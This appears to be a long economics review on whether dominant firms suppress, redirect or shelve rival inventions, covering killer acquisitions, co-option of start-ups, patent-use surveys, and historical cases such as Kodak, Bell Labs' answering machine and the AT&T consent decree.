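Schumpeter thought large firms were better placed than small ones to produce new products because they offer a more stable base for research. He also argued that perfect competition is not necessarily the best setting for research. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) summarises his view as saying that innovation requires the temporary monopolies and unusually high profits that go to pioneers. A firm that expects competitors to copy its work at once has little reason to pay for research.

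Some inventions are also worth more to larger firms. A method that saves $1 per unit is worth $1 million a year to a firm that makes a million units a year, but only $10,000 to one that makes 10,000. A small inventor can overcome this disadvantage by licensing the method to the whole industry, if other firms respect its patent. But Gilbert notes that patents give little protection in many industries. In those industries, the firm with the largest output has the most to gain from doing the research itself.

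In 1986 the economist David Teece argued that an invention is worth little without what he called complementary assets, such as factories, distribution and after-sales service. Suppose that an entrant without a sales force could earn only 12 from its product, so it would not spend 15 to finish it. An incumbent that already has the factory and the sales force might finish it for 8 and add 10 to its own profit. It could buy the project for a small sum and launch a product that the entrant would never have sold. This is the reverse of a killer acquisition, although both begin with a dominant firm buying a possible competitor.

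But the incumbent would still drop the project if finishing it cost more than the 10 it would gain. A firm with an equally good sales force and no competing product would gain more from a launch and might well go ahead. Teece's argument therefore supports selling to a large firm, but not necessarily to the one whose product is threatened. The three losing bidders for Synacthen, for example, did not own Acthar, the drug it would have competed with.

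The strength of this reply depends on whether such a buyer exists. The firm with the right factories and sales staff often has them because it already sells a competing product. A regulator deciding whether to block the sale may then have to choose between a monopolist's version of the new product and no new product at all.

The evidence for Schumpeter's view is stronger for production methods than for products. In his survey, Gilbert found modest support for the idea that large businesses profit more from improved processes, which they mostly use themselves. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation and some evidence that competition does. Such studies are hard to interpret because a firm may be large because it innovated in the past. Still, most suspected cases of suppression concern products, where the evidence for Schumpeter's view is weaker.

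### How start-ups repay their investors

The law professor Jonathan Barnett argues in *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* that acquisitions help start-ups raise money. Venture capital funds pay for most of a start-up's early growth and need to sell their stakes, or "exit", within a reasonable time. From 2004 to 2019, acquisitions made up an average of 92% of exits among American start-ups with venture backing, and stock market listings were rare. Of about 12,000 start-ups, 36% never reached an exit and 42% reached one at a loss, so a fund depends on a few very profitable sales. Barnett argues that even a modest increase in the risk that a deal won't close will lead investors to put their money elsewhere.

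Barnett also thinks the evidence for killer acquisitions is weak. In his reading, it consists of ambiguous findings from a small share of pharmaceutical deals, plus theoretical models of technology markets. In May 2019, the head of the FTC's competition bureau said he knew of no good economic evidence of a widespread problem with purchases of technology start-ups. Barnett adds that venture investment in American start-ups grew from almost $23 billion in 2005 to $133.4 billion in 2019, while large platforms were supposedly buying up their challengers.

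The investment figures are the weakest part of this case. Total investment could have grown for many other reasons, and it could have grown even as money moved away from start-ups that threatened a dominant firm. Barnett is right that there is little direct evidence of suppression outside medicines, but that is partly because suppression is harder to detect in other industries.

His financing argument is stronger, but a sale can repay investors and still end the project. In the earlier example, an entrant would gain 25 by finishing its product and competing, or perhaps 40 by selling the project to the incumbent, who would shelve it. If starting the project cost 30, investors would back it only because they expected that sale, and no customer would ever use the invention.

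One response is to block only purchases by the incumbent whose product is at risk and leave start-ups free to sell to anyone else. In the same example, however, an outside buyer would pay no more than 25, while the threatened incumbent would pay up to 60. The incumbent would pay the extra to avoid competition, but that money also rewards investors, so on Barnett's argument a rule that removes it will leave some projects without funding.

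Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that dominance in digital markets rarely lasts. Nokia and BlackBerry led the mobile phone market until Apple's iPhone and phones running Google's Android displaced them. By 2022, Google's office software had almost caught up with Microsoft's in a survey of users. These cases show that incumbents can't stop every challenger, but Apple and Google were already too large for anyone to buy and quietly close. Barnett's examples also can't include challengers that an incumbent bought before they became well known.

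His evidence on Facebook supports his argument less than it appears to. He cites a survey in which the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71% in 2014–15 to 32% in 2022. In the same survey, the share using Instagram, which Facebook's owner had bought in 2012, rose from 52% to 62%. The company therefore kept many teenagers through an acquisition even as fewer of them used Facebook. Since Instagram kept growing, this was not a killer acquisition either.

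Barnett sees the deals between large technology companies and AI developers as a division of labour like the one Teece described, in which the large companies supply money and computing power and the developers supply the inventions. Developers typically work with several large companies at once, which he thinks reduces the risk that any one of them can shut competitors out. It also makes it harder for a large company to shelve an invention outright, since an investor that doesn't control a developer can't simply close its projects. However, an investor that supplies the money and computing power may still have a say in what the developer works on.

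## The case that large firms redirect research rather than stop it

A large firm can remove the threat from a rival's project by changing the project's purpose rather than ending it. Suppose a maker of film cameras buys a start-up that is developing a phone camera, then assigns the start-up's engineers to improve the autofocus on its own cameras. The engineers still do research and the company still files patents, but the phone camera arrives later or never.

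The law professors Lemley and Wansley (2025) argue in *Coopting Disruption* that large technology companies usually deal with threatening inventions through *co-option*. This means gaining influence over a possible rival through investment, access to inputs, regulation or purchase, so that its work serves the incumbent.

### How co-option works

Lemley and Wansley think today's large technology companies have stayed dominant partly because they have learned to spot threats early and co-opt them. Microsoft took the lead in desktop operating systems from IBM, Google beat Microsoft in search, and Facebook beat Google in social networks. But in the twenty years before Lemley and Wansley wrote, no newcomer had used a new technology to threaten Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Network effects and the copying of rivals' products explain only part of this, since Microsoft had both advantages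 in the 1990s and still lost the browser market to newcomers.

The five firms begin by watching start-ups that seek their investment. Each firm invests in start-ups, and Alphabet's venture fund alone manages more than $8 billion. When founders pitch for money, they explain their technology, their plans and the obstacles they expect. Investors customarily don't sign confidentiality agreements at these meetings, so a company can learn a great deal without investing.

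If a large company invests in a start-up, it often gets a seat on the board or the right to send an observer. Its representative sees the start-up's finances and technical progress, and can nudge it toward work that complements the investor's business. Directors have a legal duty to put the start-up first, but Lemley and Wansley argue that nobody on the board has much reason to enforce it, because the founders and the other investors may all hope to sell to the large company one day.

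A large company can also choose who gets access to its data and users. Documents from a lawsuit show that a Facebook manager proposed sorting app developers into existing competitors, possible future competitors and firms whose business suited Facebook's, and restricting their data accordingly. Facebook cut off the messaging start-up MessageMe once it had grown enough to look like a competitor, while Amazon, which advertised on Facebook, had access. Founders who see this learn that it is safer to build products that suit Facebook's business.

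Regulation can help the incumbent too. In 2019 Facebook ran full-page newspaper advertisements asking governments to regulate the internet. A rule that costs every firm $1 million a year to follow hardly affects a company of Facebook's size, but could use up much of a start-up's first investment. Rules may also determine what a product looks like. AT&T and its regulators once blocked the Hush-a-Phone, a rubber attachment that quietened a telephone handset, because they feared it might damage the network.

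If a start-up becomes a threat anyway, the incumbent can buy it. In 2012 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in an email that companies like Instagram "could be very disruptive to us". The next morning he wrote that he hadn't meant Facebook should buy them to prevent competition, and that a purchase would give Facebook the people and time to build the start-ups' innovations into its main products. Lemley and Wansley treat the second email as an attempt to take back an admission, but it also fairly describes redirection.

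After the purchase, the start-up's staff report to managers who look after existing customers. They hold shares in the parent company instead of the start-up, so their pay no longer depends much on whether their project succeeds. Lemley and Wansley expect the work to gradually shift toward improving the parent's products, even if its executives sincerely wanted the original project to continue.

They accept that some purchases are useful. In the 1990s Cisco, which had 65% of the market for certain network routers, let venture capitalists fund competing solutions to a technical problem. It then bought the winner and sold the product through its own sales force. The start-ups had already invented the product, so Cisco had little research left to redirect. They think a purchase does more harm when the technology is unfinished and nobody yet knows its best use.

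### Carmakers and the robotaxi

One of Lemley and Wansley's main cases is automated driving, where the incumbents are carmakers. A robotaxi, a driverless car that passengers hail with an app, can serve many people a day. If robotaxis became cheap, fewer people would buy cars, and passengers would care little about the brand of car they rode in.

Google began developing an automated driving system in the early 2010s and met several carmakers, which showed little interest. The carmakers were working on driver assistance, such as cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead, which they could sell as an extra feature. Around the middle of the decade they seemed to change their minds. General Motors bought the start-up Cruise in 2016, reportedly for $1 billion, and said it would work on robotaxis. Ford promised $1 billion to another start-up, Argo AI, in 2017, and Volkswagen later invested in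 it.

The technology then turned out to need more time and money than the carmakers were willing to spend. GM forced out Cruise's chief executive, partly because he wanted to work only on robotaxis while GM wanted help with driver assistance. Ford shut down Argo and said it would concentrate on driver assistance instead.

Both carmakers moved effort from a product that threatened car sales to one that supported them, which is good evidence of redirection. It is weaker evidence that they did so to protect those sales, because Uber, which made no cars, also gave up. It handed its programme to a start-up for no cash after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian. But Alphabet's Waymo, which also had no car sales to protect, kept going and by late 2023 had driven about 7 million miles without a backup driver. A different owner might therefore have taken Argo further, but it would have needed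 a lot of money and patience.

The case also covers only part of the theory. Lemley and Wansley show carmakers investing, buying and reassigning, but give no example of carmakers rationing data or seeking rules to keep robotaxis out. The carmakers couldn't redirect the whole field because they didn't control Waymo.

### How the hope of a sale changes the invention

A start-up may change direction before anyone buys it. *The Novelty of Innovation* (2021), by the economists Steven Callander and Niko Matouschek, models an entrant that decides how different its product will be from the incumbent's, where a more novel product is riskier.

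Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2021), in *Arrow Meets Hotelling*, set out the mathematics. Products lie along a line. The incumbent's product is at 0 and has a known quality, v₀. The quality of an untried product at distance l follows a normal distribution with

mean v₀ + μl and variance σ²|l|,

where μ is the expected change in quality per unit of distance and σ² measures how quickly uncertainty grows. Suppose v₀ is 10, μ is 0 and σ² is 4. A product at distance 1 then has a standard deviation of 2, and one at distance 9 has a standard deviation of 6. The chance of a quality above 16 is about 0.1% for the close product and 16% for the distant one. The distant product is also just as likely to come out below 4.

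Callander and Matouschek find that an independent entrant chooses a more novel product than an incumbent would if it owned both products. A product similar to the incumbent's would take more of its customers but lead to a price war, and they find that avoiding the price war matters more to the entrant. An incumbent that owned both products could set both prices, so it would not need to make them different to avoid a price war.

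This result depends on how firms set prices. Callander and colleagues show that if firms can charge each customer a different price, the two forces cancel exactly and ownership makes no difference to novelty. The entrant is bolder again if customers find it costly to switch brands.

If the incumbent can buy the entrant after it innovates, the result reverses, and the entrant chooses a less novel product than the incumbent would. An example with invented numbers illustrates why a possible sale makes an entrant more cautious. The incumbent earns 100 before entry, and the two firms split any gain from a sale equally.

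| | Close product | Novel product |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent earns if they compete | 45 | 96 |
| Entrant earns if they compete | 20 | 30 |
| One owner earns from both products | 105 | 130 |
| Joint gain from a sale | 40 | 4 |
| Entrant receives from a sale | 40 | 32 |

An entrant will choose the novel product and earn 30 if it can't sell to the incumbent, but if it can, it will choose the close product and receive 40. The prospect of a sale makes entry more profitable, which should attract more entrants, but it also gives each of them a reason to be less original. The incumbent pays mainly to avoid competition, and the close product threatens it most. Owning that product adds only 5 to the incumbent's profit, so the incumbent may shelve it after the purchase.

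An entrant may be cautious and stay close to the incumbent's product if it expects to sell itself to the incumbent, which would pay to avoid a price war. A buyer from another industry would pay nothing for that, so an entrant hoping for such a buyer would have no reason to stay close.

A novel product also does not always threaten the incumbent. In *The Novelty of Innovation*, an independent entrant chooses a bolder product than the incumbent would, but is less likely to disrupt the incumbent than the incumbent is to disrupt itself. Redirecting research toward safer work can therefore deprive the public of a new kind of product even where it does little to protect the incumbent.

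### What is lost when the amount of research stays the same

In *Innovation on Rugged Technological Landscapes*, Callander, Lambert and Matouschek distinguish inventions that extend a technology's frontier from those that fill a niche between existing products. A drug that works in a new way shows other researchers where to look next. A slightly better version of an existing drug may help many patients, but it leaves less room for further improvements. In their model, success at the frontier leads to more innovation, while success in a niche discourages it.

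When a firm shifts from frontier to niche work, the frontier product goes unfinished, and other firms can also lose the chance to learn from it. In the model's simulations, stronger competition reduced the number of innovations but left the public better off, because firms did more frontier work and consumers got more value from the products that existed. Callander and colleagues conclude that the number of new products is only a partial guide to their value, not that fewer innovations are generally better.

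Patent counts have the same weakness. If a team files ten patents a year on robotaxis before it is bought, and ten a year on keeping ordinary cars in their lanes afterward, the count stays the same. To find the redirection, a researcher would have to sort the patents by subject and compare them with those of similar teams that stayed independent. Even then, the new subject might be the better one if the robotaxi work was making no progress.

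### Firms that turn away without meaning to

Established firms may neglect radical inventions without intending to protect their profits. Larouche and de Streel (2023), in *Disruptive Innovation and Antitrust*, describe disruptive innovation as displacing an incumbent despite, or even because of, the choices that made the incumbent successful.

In the best-known version of this explanation, from the management scholar Clayton Christensen, middle managers build their careers on pleasing existing customers, who usually want a better version of what they already buy. A disruptive product often starts out worse by those customers' standards, as the first phone cameras did, and appeals to other people. Managers therefore see little reason to support it and may not pass the idea on to senior executives. Rebecca Henderson, who studied makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, emphasised how firms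 organise engineering knowledge. A firm that divides its engineers according to the parts of its current product can be slow to understand an invention that keeps the parts but changes how they fit together.

Large firms also give each idea fewer chances to get funded. Suppose any one decision-maker has a 10% chance of backing an unusual project. Inside a company with a single gatekeeper, that is the project's only chance. A founder who can approach ten investors, each deciding independently, has a 65% chance that at least one will agree.

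Reorganising a company around a radical product is also expensive, which may deter incumbents from trying, according to research reviewed in *Productivity Implications of R&D, Innovation, and Capital Accumulation for Incumbents and Entrants* (2022). But the review also notes that firms which have innovated before are more likely to do so again, so age and size don't always make a firm slow. Berglund and Sandström (2014), in *A new perspective on the innovator's dilemma*, studied the move from closed-circuit television to digital video surveillance and suggested that entrants may simply be more inclined to act entrepreneurially.

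### Telling the explanations apart

Inertia and co-option can occur together. In Lemley and Wansley's account, executives buy start-ups partly because they know their own company would struggle to build something disruptive. But a firm that suffers only from inertia will ignore a promising start-up, as the carmakers ignored Google at first, while a firm practising co-option will seek the start-up out and may restrict its access to data just as it becomes a rival.

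Inertia should slow any unfamiliar project, even one that doesn't threaten the firm's products. If a firm mainly ends or redirects projects that overlap with its own products, it is more likely to be protecting its profits than acting out of inertia. Cunningham and colleagues use this test. An investigator can distinguish suppression from redirection by tracking the staff and the technology after a purchase. The technology goes unused if the buyer suppressed it, but if the buyer redirected the research, the same inventors work on its main products or parts of their invention appear in them.

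*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes how the economist Mitsuru Igami used data on hard drives to separate some of these causes. When 5.25-inch drives were standard, entrants were much more likely than incumbents to adopt the new 3.5-inch format. Igami's model included three possible causes of this gap: the loss of existing sales, the wish to pre-empt rivals, and differences in the cost of innovating. He estimated that the loss of existing sales explained at least 57% of the gap, even though incumbents could innovate more cheaply. That favours Arrow's replacement effect over inertia, at least in this industry.

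In Callander and colleagues' model, innovation can stop without anyone blocking it, because one disappointing product at a technology's frontier discourages the next attempt. A firm that continued might find something valuable, but its competitors would capture much of the benefit. This explanation is more likely if firms with no ties to an incumbent abandon the same line of research.

### The objections, and the rules Lemley and Wansley propose

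The main difficulty with the theory of co-option is that each step can look like ordinary business, as Lemley and Wansley admit. A company with no hostile intent would still invest in technology close to its own, control access to its data and hire good engineers. Facebook, for example, also cut off an app that searched for users' friends in swimsuits, and Lemley and Wansley think it was right to. The theory is hard to disprove because both an investment and a refusal to share data can count as signs of co-option. It is most convincing when a company's own documents show why it acted, as with MessageMe.

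Large companies also fail to contain many rivals. Google closed its social network, Spotify still leads music streaming despite Apple's competing service, and TikTok kept growing after Instagram copied its short videos. Lemley and Wansley consider large technology companies' investments in AI start-ups the clearest case of co-option, so those deals are an important test of the theory.

They propose four changes to American policy:

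- Since 1914, the law has barred the same person from serving as a director of two competing companies, with exceptions where they compete for few sales. Lemley and Wansley would extend this to start-ups that plan to compete but have no revenue yet, and would cover board observers and ordinary managers.
- A monopolist that sells data or network access to some firms would have to offer comparable terms to others, unless they compete in the market the data came from. It could still refuse for a good reason, such as privacy, and only governments could sue.
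- Lawmakers would treat incumbents' requests for regulation with suspicion, avoid limits on who may enter a market, and sometimes exempt small firms for a time.
- The authorities would presume that a purchase by any of the five companies is illegal if the start-up works on a listed technology, beginning with generative AI and virtual reality. To overcome this, the firms would have to show that the start-up would fail without the deal and that nobody else could buy it.

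The last proposal addresses a gap in the law. An incumbent with a 5% risk of losing $10 billion would rationally pay up to $500 million to remove that risk. But courts generally ask whether a merger would more likely than not harm competition, and a 5% risk is far below that standard.

The proposal would probably also block useful deals. Suppose a start-up could survive alone but would reach ten times as many customers if Microsoft bought it. The deal would fail the test because the start-up doesn't need the sale to survive, even if Microsoft didn't plan to change its work. Cisco's purchases in the 1990s might have failed a similar test. Lemley and Wansley reply that other companies could still buy the start-up, and that investors are too keen on the listed technologies to stay away. That seems plausible for fashionable technologies, but less so for a start-up whose only serious bidder is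 one of the five.

Economic models support different conclusions about how strict acquisition rules should be. Callander and Matouschek see a case for a strict policy because it would encourage entrants to be bolder. In *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*, Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel (2024) find that a ban on acquisitions would either reduce innovation overall or leave it unchanged. Both could be right if a strict policy led to fewer inventions but more original ones.

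## Do large firms leave useful inventions unused?

Large firms leave roughly two in five of their patents unused, according to the inventors named on them. Some of those inventions might have sold well under another owner, but many would not have sold at all, and counting unused patents doesn't distinguish between them. Better evidence comes from one company's internal papers, an industry's switch to a new product, and a legal settlement that let other firms use a monopolist's patents for free.

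### Surveys of laboratories and inventors

In 1994 Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories run by American manufacturers. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), they report that 96% gave the prevention of copying as a reason for patenting new products. Blocking, which means keeping others from patenting related inventions, came second with 82%. These answers concern motives, and a firm may still sell an invention it patented to block rivals.

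Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007), in *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*, asked the inventors of 27,531 European patents from the mid-1990s how each patent was used, and received answers about 9,017. The owners had neither used nor licensed about 36% of these. They had applied for roughly half of the unused patents to block competitors. Giuri and colleagues call only the other half "sleeping", although the theory of sleeping patents is mostly about patents meant to block.

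*Used, blocking and sleeping patents* (Torrisi, Gambardella and colleagues, 2016) reports on a larger survey of inventors in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States. The survey ran from 2009 to 2011, received 23,044 responses and covered European patent applications from 2003 to 2005. The main results are for firms' granted and pending patents.

| Survey and type of firm | Used, licensed or sold | Unused, filed to block | Unused, filed for other reasons |
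|---|---|---|---|
| Giuri and colleagues, large firms | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Giuri and colleagues, medium-sized firms | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Giuri and colleagues, small firms | 82% | 10% | 9% |
| Torrisi and colleagues, all firms | 61% | 26% | 13% |
| Torrisi and colleagues, large firms | 56% | 30% | 14% |

Licensing accounts for part of the difference between large and small firms. In the first survey, small firms licensed about a quarter of their patents, while large firms licensed less than a tenth. When Torrisi and colleagues adjusted for technology, country and the number of patents a firm held, firms with more than 1,000 employees were not significantly more likely than firms with fewer than 250 to own unused blocking patents. Firms with many patents were more likely to own such patents, whatever their size.

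Firms used the inventions they patented to block competitors about as often as their other patented inventions. Torrisi and colleagues count a patent as blocking if the inventor rated blocking an important reason for filing it. By that standard, firms filed 67% of all their patents to block competitors. The share is also 67% among unused patents, which make up 39.4% of all patents, while those both unused and filed to block make up 26.3%. The two shares are nearly equal for American patents, for Japanese patents, and for chemicals and pharmaceuticals too. If firms commonly patented inventions to keep them out of use, blocking should be a more frequent motive among the unused patents. The 26.3% figure is therefore not a measure of suppression, although these averages could conceal a few deliberate cases.

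One result does fit the theory that firms hold idle patents to pre-empt rivals they expect to enter the market. Unused blocking patents were more common when the inventor recalled several other parties competing for the same patent. They were also more common when examiners had found earlier patents that cast doubt on the invention's novelty, so many of them may be weak patents that a determined rival could challenge in court if it could afford to.

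### Why non-use alone does not show suppression

Many unused patents cover inventions that aren't worth launching, so no other owner would have taken them further. Inventors in the first survey thought that about 68% of their patents were worth less than €1 million, and 8% less than €30,000. A check against managers' answers suggested that inventors guess slightly high. Large firms have more of these low-value patents because they employ their own patent staff, so one more application costs them little, and they patent minor inventions that a small firm wouldn't.

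Other patents are unused because their owners are not ready to use them yet. The second survey reached inventors between four and eight years after the first filing, and a successful drug can take longer than that to reach pharmacies. This may partly explain why firms had left nearly half of their chemical and pharmaceutical patents unused. An owner may also hold an early invention until demand or a related technology makes it worth the investment. Torrisi and colleagues warn that compulsory licensing would destroy the value of the option to wait and weaken the incentive to begin long research projects.

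In electronics, a single product can depend on patents owned by many companies. A manufacturer may keep a stock of unused patents to countersue competitors or trade licences with them. In the survey by Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 59% of laboratories gave preventing lawsuits as a reason for patenting products. Such patents may raise costs for newcomers that have no patents to trade, but the owner isn't holding back a better product.

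Patents that fence off close substitutes for a firm's own product give the most reason to suspect suppression. Suppose a drug company sells one molecule and patents nine relatives that would work about as well. The company has little reason to pay to test the nine, since they would mostly take sales from the drug it already sells. A competitor might have developed one of them and sold it for less. This example is close to Gilbert's example of a sleeping patent, except that one of the nine might have turned out to be the better drug. Torrisi and colleagues find unused blocking patents particularly common in pharmaceuticals and cosmetics, where a few patents can cover a whole product.

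The surveys also have gaps. Many inventors didn't know what had become of their patents, and the second survey's figures exclude about 40% of the firms' patents because answers were missing or "don't know." Such answers were more common at large firms, where suppression is most in question.

An owner can also suppress competing products with a patent that it uses. Scott and Spadavecchia (2023), in *Patents, industry control, and the rise of the giant American corporation*, describe how United States Gypsum organised a cartel in the late 1920s by licensing its patented wallboard. The price of the patented board rose from $14 to $20. The cartel discouraged licensees from making unpatented board, which was not very different, and they eventually stopped. The cartel lasted about twenty years before the courts found it illegal. A survey would have recorded the patents as used and licensed, so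 the share of unused patents doesn't set an upper limit on suppression either.

### Matching patents to products on the shelf

Product launches are easier to check than inventors' recollections. In *Patents to Products* (2023), Argente, Baslandze and colleagues combined American patent records with barcode data from shops for 2006 to 2015. The data cover about 1.4 million products, from yogurt to batteries, and nearly 35,000 consumer goods firms.

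Argente and colleagues first sorted the products into 400 categories, grouping disposable cups with disposable dishes, for example. They listed the words that described each category, taken from the shop data and from Wikipedia articles about the products, and made a similar list for each patent. They then scored how much each patent's list overlapped with each category's, giving more weight to distinctive words. They assigned each patent to the highest-scoring category in which its owner sold products, unless that score was very low. Kellogg Insight's *How Big Companies Use Patents to Play Defense* (2026) gives the example of a patent for water-soluble film, which the researchers matched to Tide Pods, a laundry detergent sold in dissolving packets.

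The researchers matched about 190,000 of the firms' 505,000 patent applications from those years to products. Most of the others probably concern manufacturing methods or goods outside the data. For two large companies, Procter & Gamble and Kimberly-Clark, the researchers could compare their matches with the companies' own published lists of which patents protect which products. The matches agreed with the lists in about 70% of cases.

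This method can show whether new products tend to follow when a firm files more patents in a category, but not whether the firm used a particular patent. On average, the link is positive but weak. A 10% increase in filings goes with a 0.4% increase in new products the next year. The link is significantly weaker for larger firms. The largest fifth of firms in a category file more patents than the smallest fifth, yet they launch only one new product a year for every seven they already sell, compared with one for every five among the smallest.

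Large firms' patents also seem to bring in revenue without leading to new products. After a small firm files patents, its new products account for all of the extra revenue, but a market leader's revenue rises by more than its new products can explain. Competitors launch fewer products in the same category when market leaders file more patents, but not when smaller firms do.

Argente and colleagues attribute this partly to the replacement effect and partly to how much profit a patent protects. In their model, a firm with an idea decides separately whether to patent it and whether to bring it to market. Suppose a patent costs 1 and reduces the chance that a newcomer will displace the firm by five percentage points. That protection is worth 0.5 to a firm earning 10, so the firm won't pay for a patent it doesn't plan to use. It is worth 5 to a firm earning 100, so that firm will pay for the patent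 even if it doesn't plan to use it.

Leaders might take longer to turn patents into products, or they might license their patents to others, but neither of these innocent explanations accounts for the weak link between patents and products at large firms. Leaders' patents also tend to be less original and to attract fewer later citations, and they appear more often in lawsuits.

The evidence on competitors is less secure because nobody assigned the patents at random. A leader may file more patents in a category that is running out of new ideas, where competitors would launch fewer products even without those patents. Comparing the same firm and category over time only partly removes this problem.

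In the model, an estimated 62% of an average firm's patents are strategic, meaning that they deter competitors without leading to a product. For the largest firms, the estimate is 84%. These shares are inferred using the model's assumptions, not observed, and they are well above the share of unused patents that inventors report in surveys. The surveys also count a patent as used if it improves a factory process or leads to a licence, neither of which would appear as a new barcode. A later version, Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), repeats the findings on firm size, revenue and competitors, but its abstract no longer gives a percentage.

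According to the same model, strategic patents reduce the rate at which newcomers' products displace those of market leaders by only 2.5%. So even if most patents are strategic, the typical one blocks very little, which agrees with Gilbert's view that competitors can usually find a way around a patent.

One of the researchers, Sara Moreira, told Kellogg Insight that an additional patent is "nothing" to a large company with lawyers on its staff. She and her colleagues suggest that patent offices could ask for a working prototype, or for evidence that the owner has brought the idea to market or is trying to. Such a rule would make idle patents more expensive to hold, but it would be hardest on inventors who have no factory and are still looking for a partner. Germany has a milder rule: an owner who agrees to license anyone for a reasonable fee pays less to keep the patent in force. According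 to Torrisi and colleagues, owners make this offer for about 6% of German patents. The discount is unlikely to tempt a firm whose patent is valuable because competitors can't use it.

Firms that use more of their patents seem to do better. *The Value of Corporate Patent Utilization* (Harford, He and Qiu, 2026) compares the text of American firms' patents with their product announcements from 2002 to 2022. It counts a patent as used if its text is unusually similar to the description of a product that the same firm launched within about five years. A firm whose patent use is one standard deviation higher launches 30% more new products the following year, and its sales grow about one percentage point faster over the next three years.

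Harford and colleagues' measure ranks firms but can't show how many patents go unused overall, because they chose the cut-off, the most similar fifth of all patent-product pairs. Successful firms might also use more of their patents simply because they have more money for launches. To address this, Harford and colleagues look at changes in patent use across a whole technology, excluding the firm and its competitors, and still find that firms benefit from using their patents. Firms with few competitors benefit less than those in competitive markets, as Arrow's argument would suggest.

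Harford and colleagues' main example of a firm harmed by leaving an invention unused is Kodak. Its engineers Gareth Lloyd and Steven Sasson applied for a patent on a digital camera in 1977, but managers kept it out of the product line because they feared it would take sales from film. The decision was more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because the first prototype took 23 seconds to record a black-and-white picture of 10,000 pixels. But Kodak held back for too long, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012. Photographers still got digital cameras, because Kodak couldn't stop other companies from making them.

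### Magnetic recording at Bell Laboratories

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, had more power than Kodak to keep an invention from its customers. By 1934, Clarence Hickman, an engineer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had built an answering machine that recorded callers' messages on magnetic tape. The historian Mark Clark, who found Hickman's notebooks in the company's archives, writes in *Suppressing Innovation* (1993) that AT&T refused to develop magnetic recording for consumers and discouraged others from developing it.

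The managers said they feared that people would telephone less if they knew that someone could record them. Business customers might worry that a recording would be used to challenge a written contract. Others would stop discussing private or improper matters on the phone. The managers thought recording would "change the whole nature of telephone conversations".

Clark's evidence is stronger than a count of unused patents because it shows why the invention went unused. Hickman's machine worked, but managers objected that it might harm the company's main business. This is a slightly unusual form of the replacement effect, since an answering machine doesn't replace a telephone. Suppose AT&T expected to earn 5 from answering machines but lose 10 from calls. It would have shelved the machine, whereas a manufacturer with no income from calls would have expected only the gain of 5 and sold it.

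Other companies developed magnetic recording further. The German company AEG showed a tape recorder in Berlin in 1935, and American firms began to build on the German machines after the Second World War. AT&T therefore delayed only one use of the technology, in one country. It could do so mainly because it controlled the telephone network and could forbid customers to attach other companies' equipment, as it did with the Hush-a-Phone. In 1947 the federal regulator allowed people to connect recorders to telephone lines if a regular beep warned the other party.

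The managers also appear to have been wrong. Answering machines eventually became common, and people kept making calls. A firm may therefore suppress an invention that would not have harmed it. Economic models tend to exclude this possibility because they assume that firms estimate their losses correctly.

How much customers lost in the 1930s is uncertain, because recording equipment was bulky and expensive, and few households may have wanted it during the Depression. Hickman's machine shows that a large firm can suppress a working invention, but it is little evidence of how often this happens, because historians are more likely to write about a striking case than about the many projects that a laboratory dropped for dull reasons.

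### Why makers of hard drives were slow to switch

Mitsuru Igami's *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) examines the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch hard drives, covering the industry from 1981 to 1998. To explain why established firms were slower to switch than entrants, Igami had to separate the effects of three factors. Established firms had a reason to wait because they would lose existing sales, and a reason to hurry because they wanted to pre-empt competitors. Their development costs might also have differed from those of entrants.

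An invented example shows how these forces combine. Suppose a firm can earn 50 from the small drive, but an established firm would lose 30 from lower sales of its large drive, so launching adds only 20. If waiting would let competitors take another 10 of its profit, launching is worth 30. Development costs the established firm 35 and an entrant 45. The entrant goes ahead because 50 is more than 45. The established firm waits because 30 is less than 35, despite its lower development cost and the threat of competition. If it ignored the lost sales of its large drive, it would go ahead too.

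An observer can see prices, sales and launch dates, but not these motives. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily customers would replace one size of drive with the other. He used this estimate to calculate what each firm would earn from selling either drive or both, given what its competitors sold. He then inferred the cost of development. For example, if firms often delayed a launch that would have earned them a lot, the cost must have been high.

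He used these estimates to simulate the industry again, removing one force at a time. In the simulation where established firms ignored the small drive's effect on their existing sales, the gap between them and the entrants shrank by at least 57%. The other two forces both sped up established firms, so neither explains any of the delay.

Other causes account for up to 43% of the gap. They may include inertia, which Clayton Christensen had used to explain the troubles of firms in this industry. Igami's percentages depend on his model, which assumes that firms look ahead and correctly predict how their competitors will respond. If managers did not foresee the small drive, Igami could have counted some of their slowness as a calculated choice.

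The established firms did not suppress the small drive, because they could not stop entrants from making it. Even a strong replacement effect may therefore do customers limited harm where new firms can enter the market freely. Customers would probably have fared worse if one firm had controlled the patents or the only way to reach them, as AT&T did with telephones.

### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

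In 1949 the American government sued AT&T and its manufacturing company, Western Electric, for monopolising telephone equipment. The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly and Western Electric. In return, it had to license all its existing patents to other American firms without charge, except for a few firms that already had their own agreements with it. It also had to stay out of most other industries. The decree covered nearly 8,000 patents, many of which had nothing to do with telephones.

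In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used the decree as a natural experiment. A patent usually cites the earlier patents its invention builds on, so they counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's before and after 1956. They compared these counts with citations to unaffected patents from the same years and fields of technology. If citations to both groups had followed the same trend before the decree and only citations to Bell's patents then rose, free licensing was the likely cause.

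In a 2017 version of the study, Watzinger and colleagues estimated that later inventions cited Bell's patents 17% more often over the first five years than they otherwise would have. Most of the increase came from young and small companies, which suggests that Bell's patents had been a bigger obstacle to them than to large firms. A large firm could more easily pay Bell's fees or offer patents of its own in exchange.

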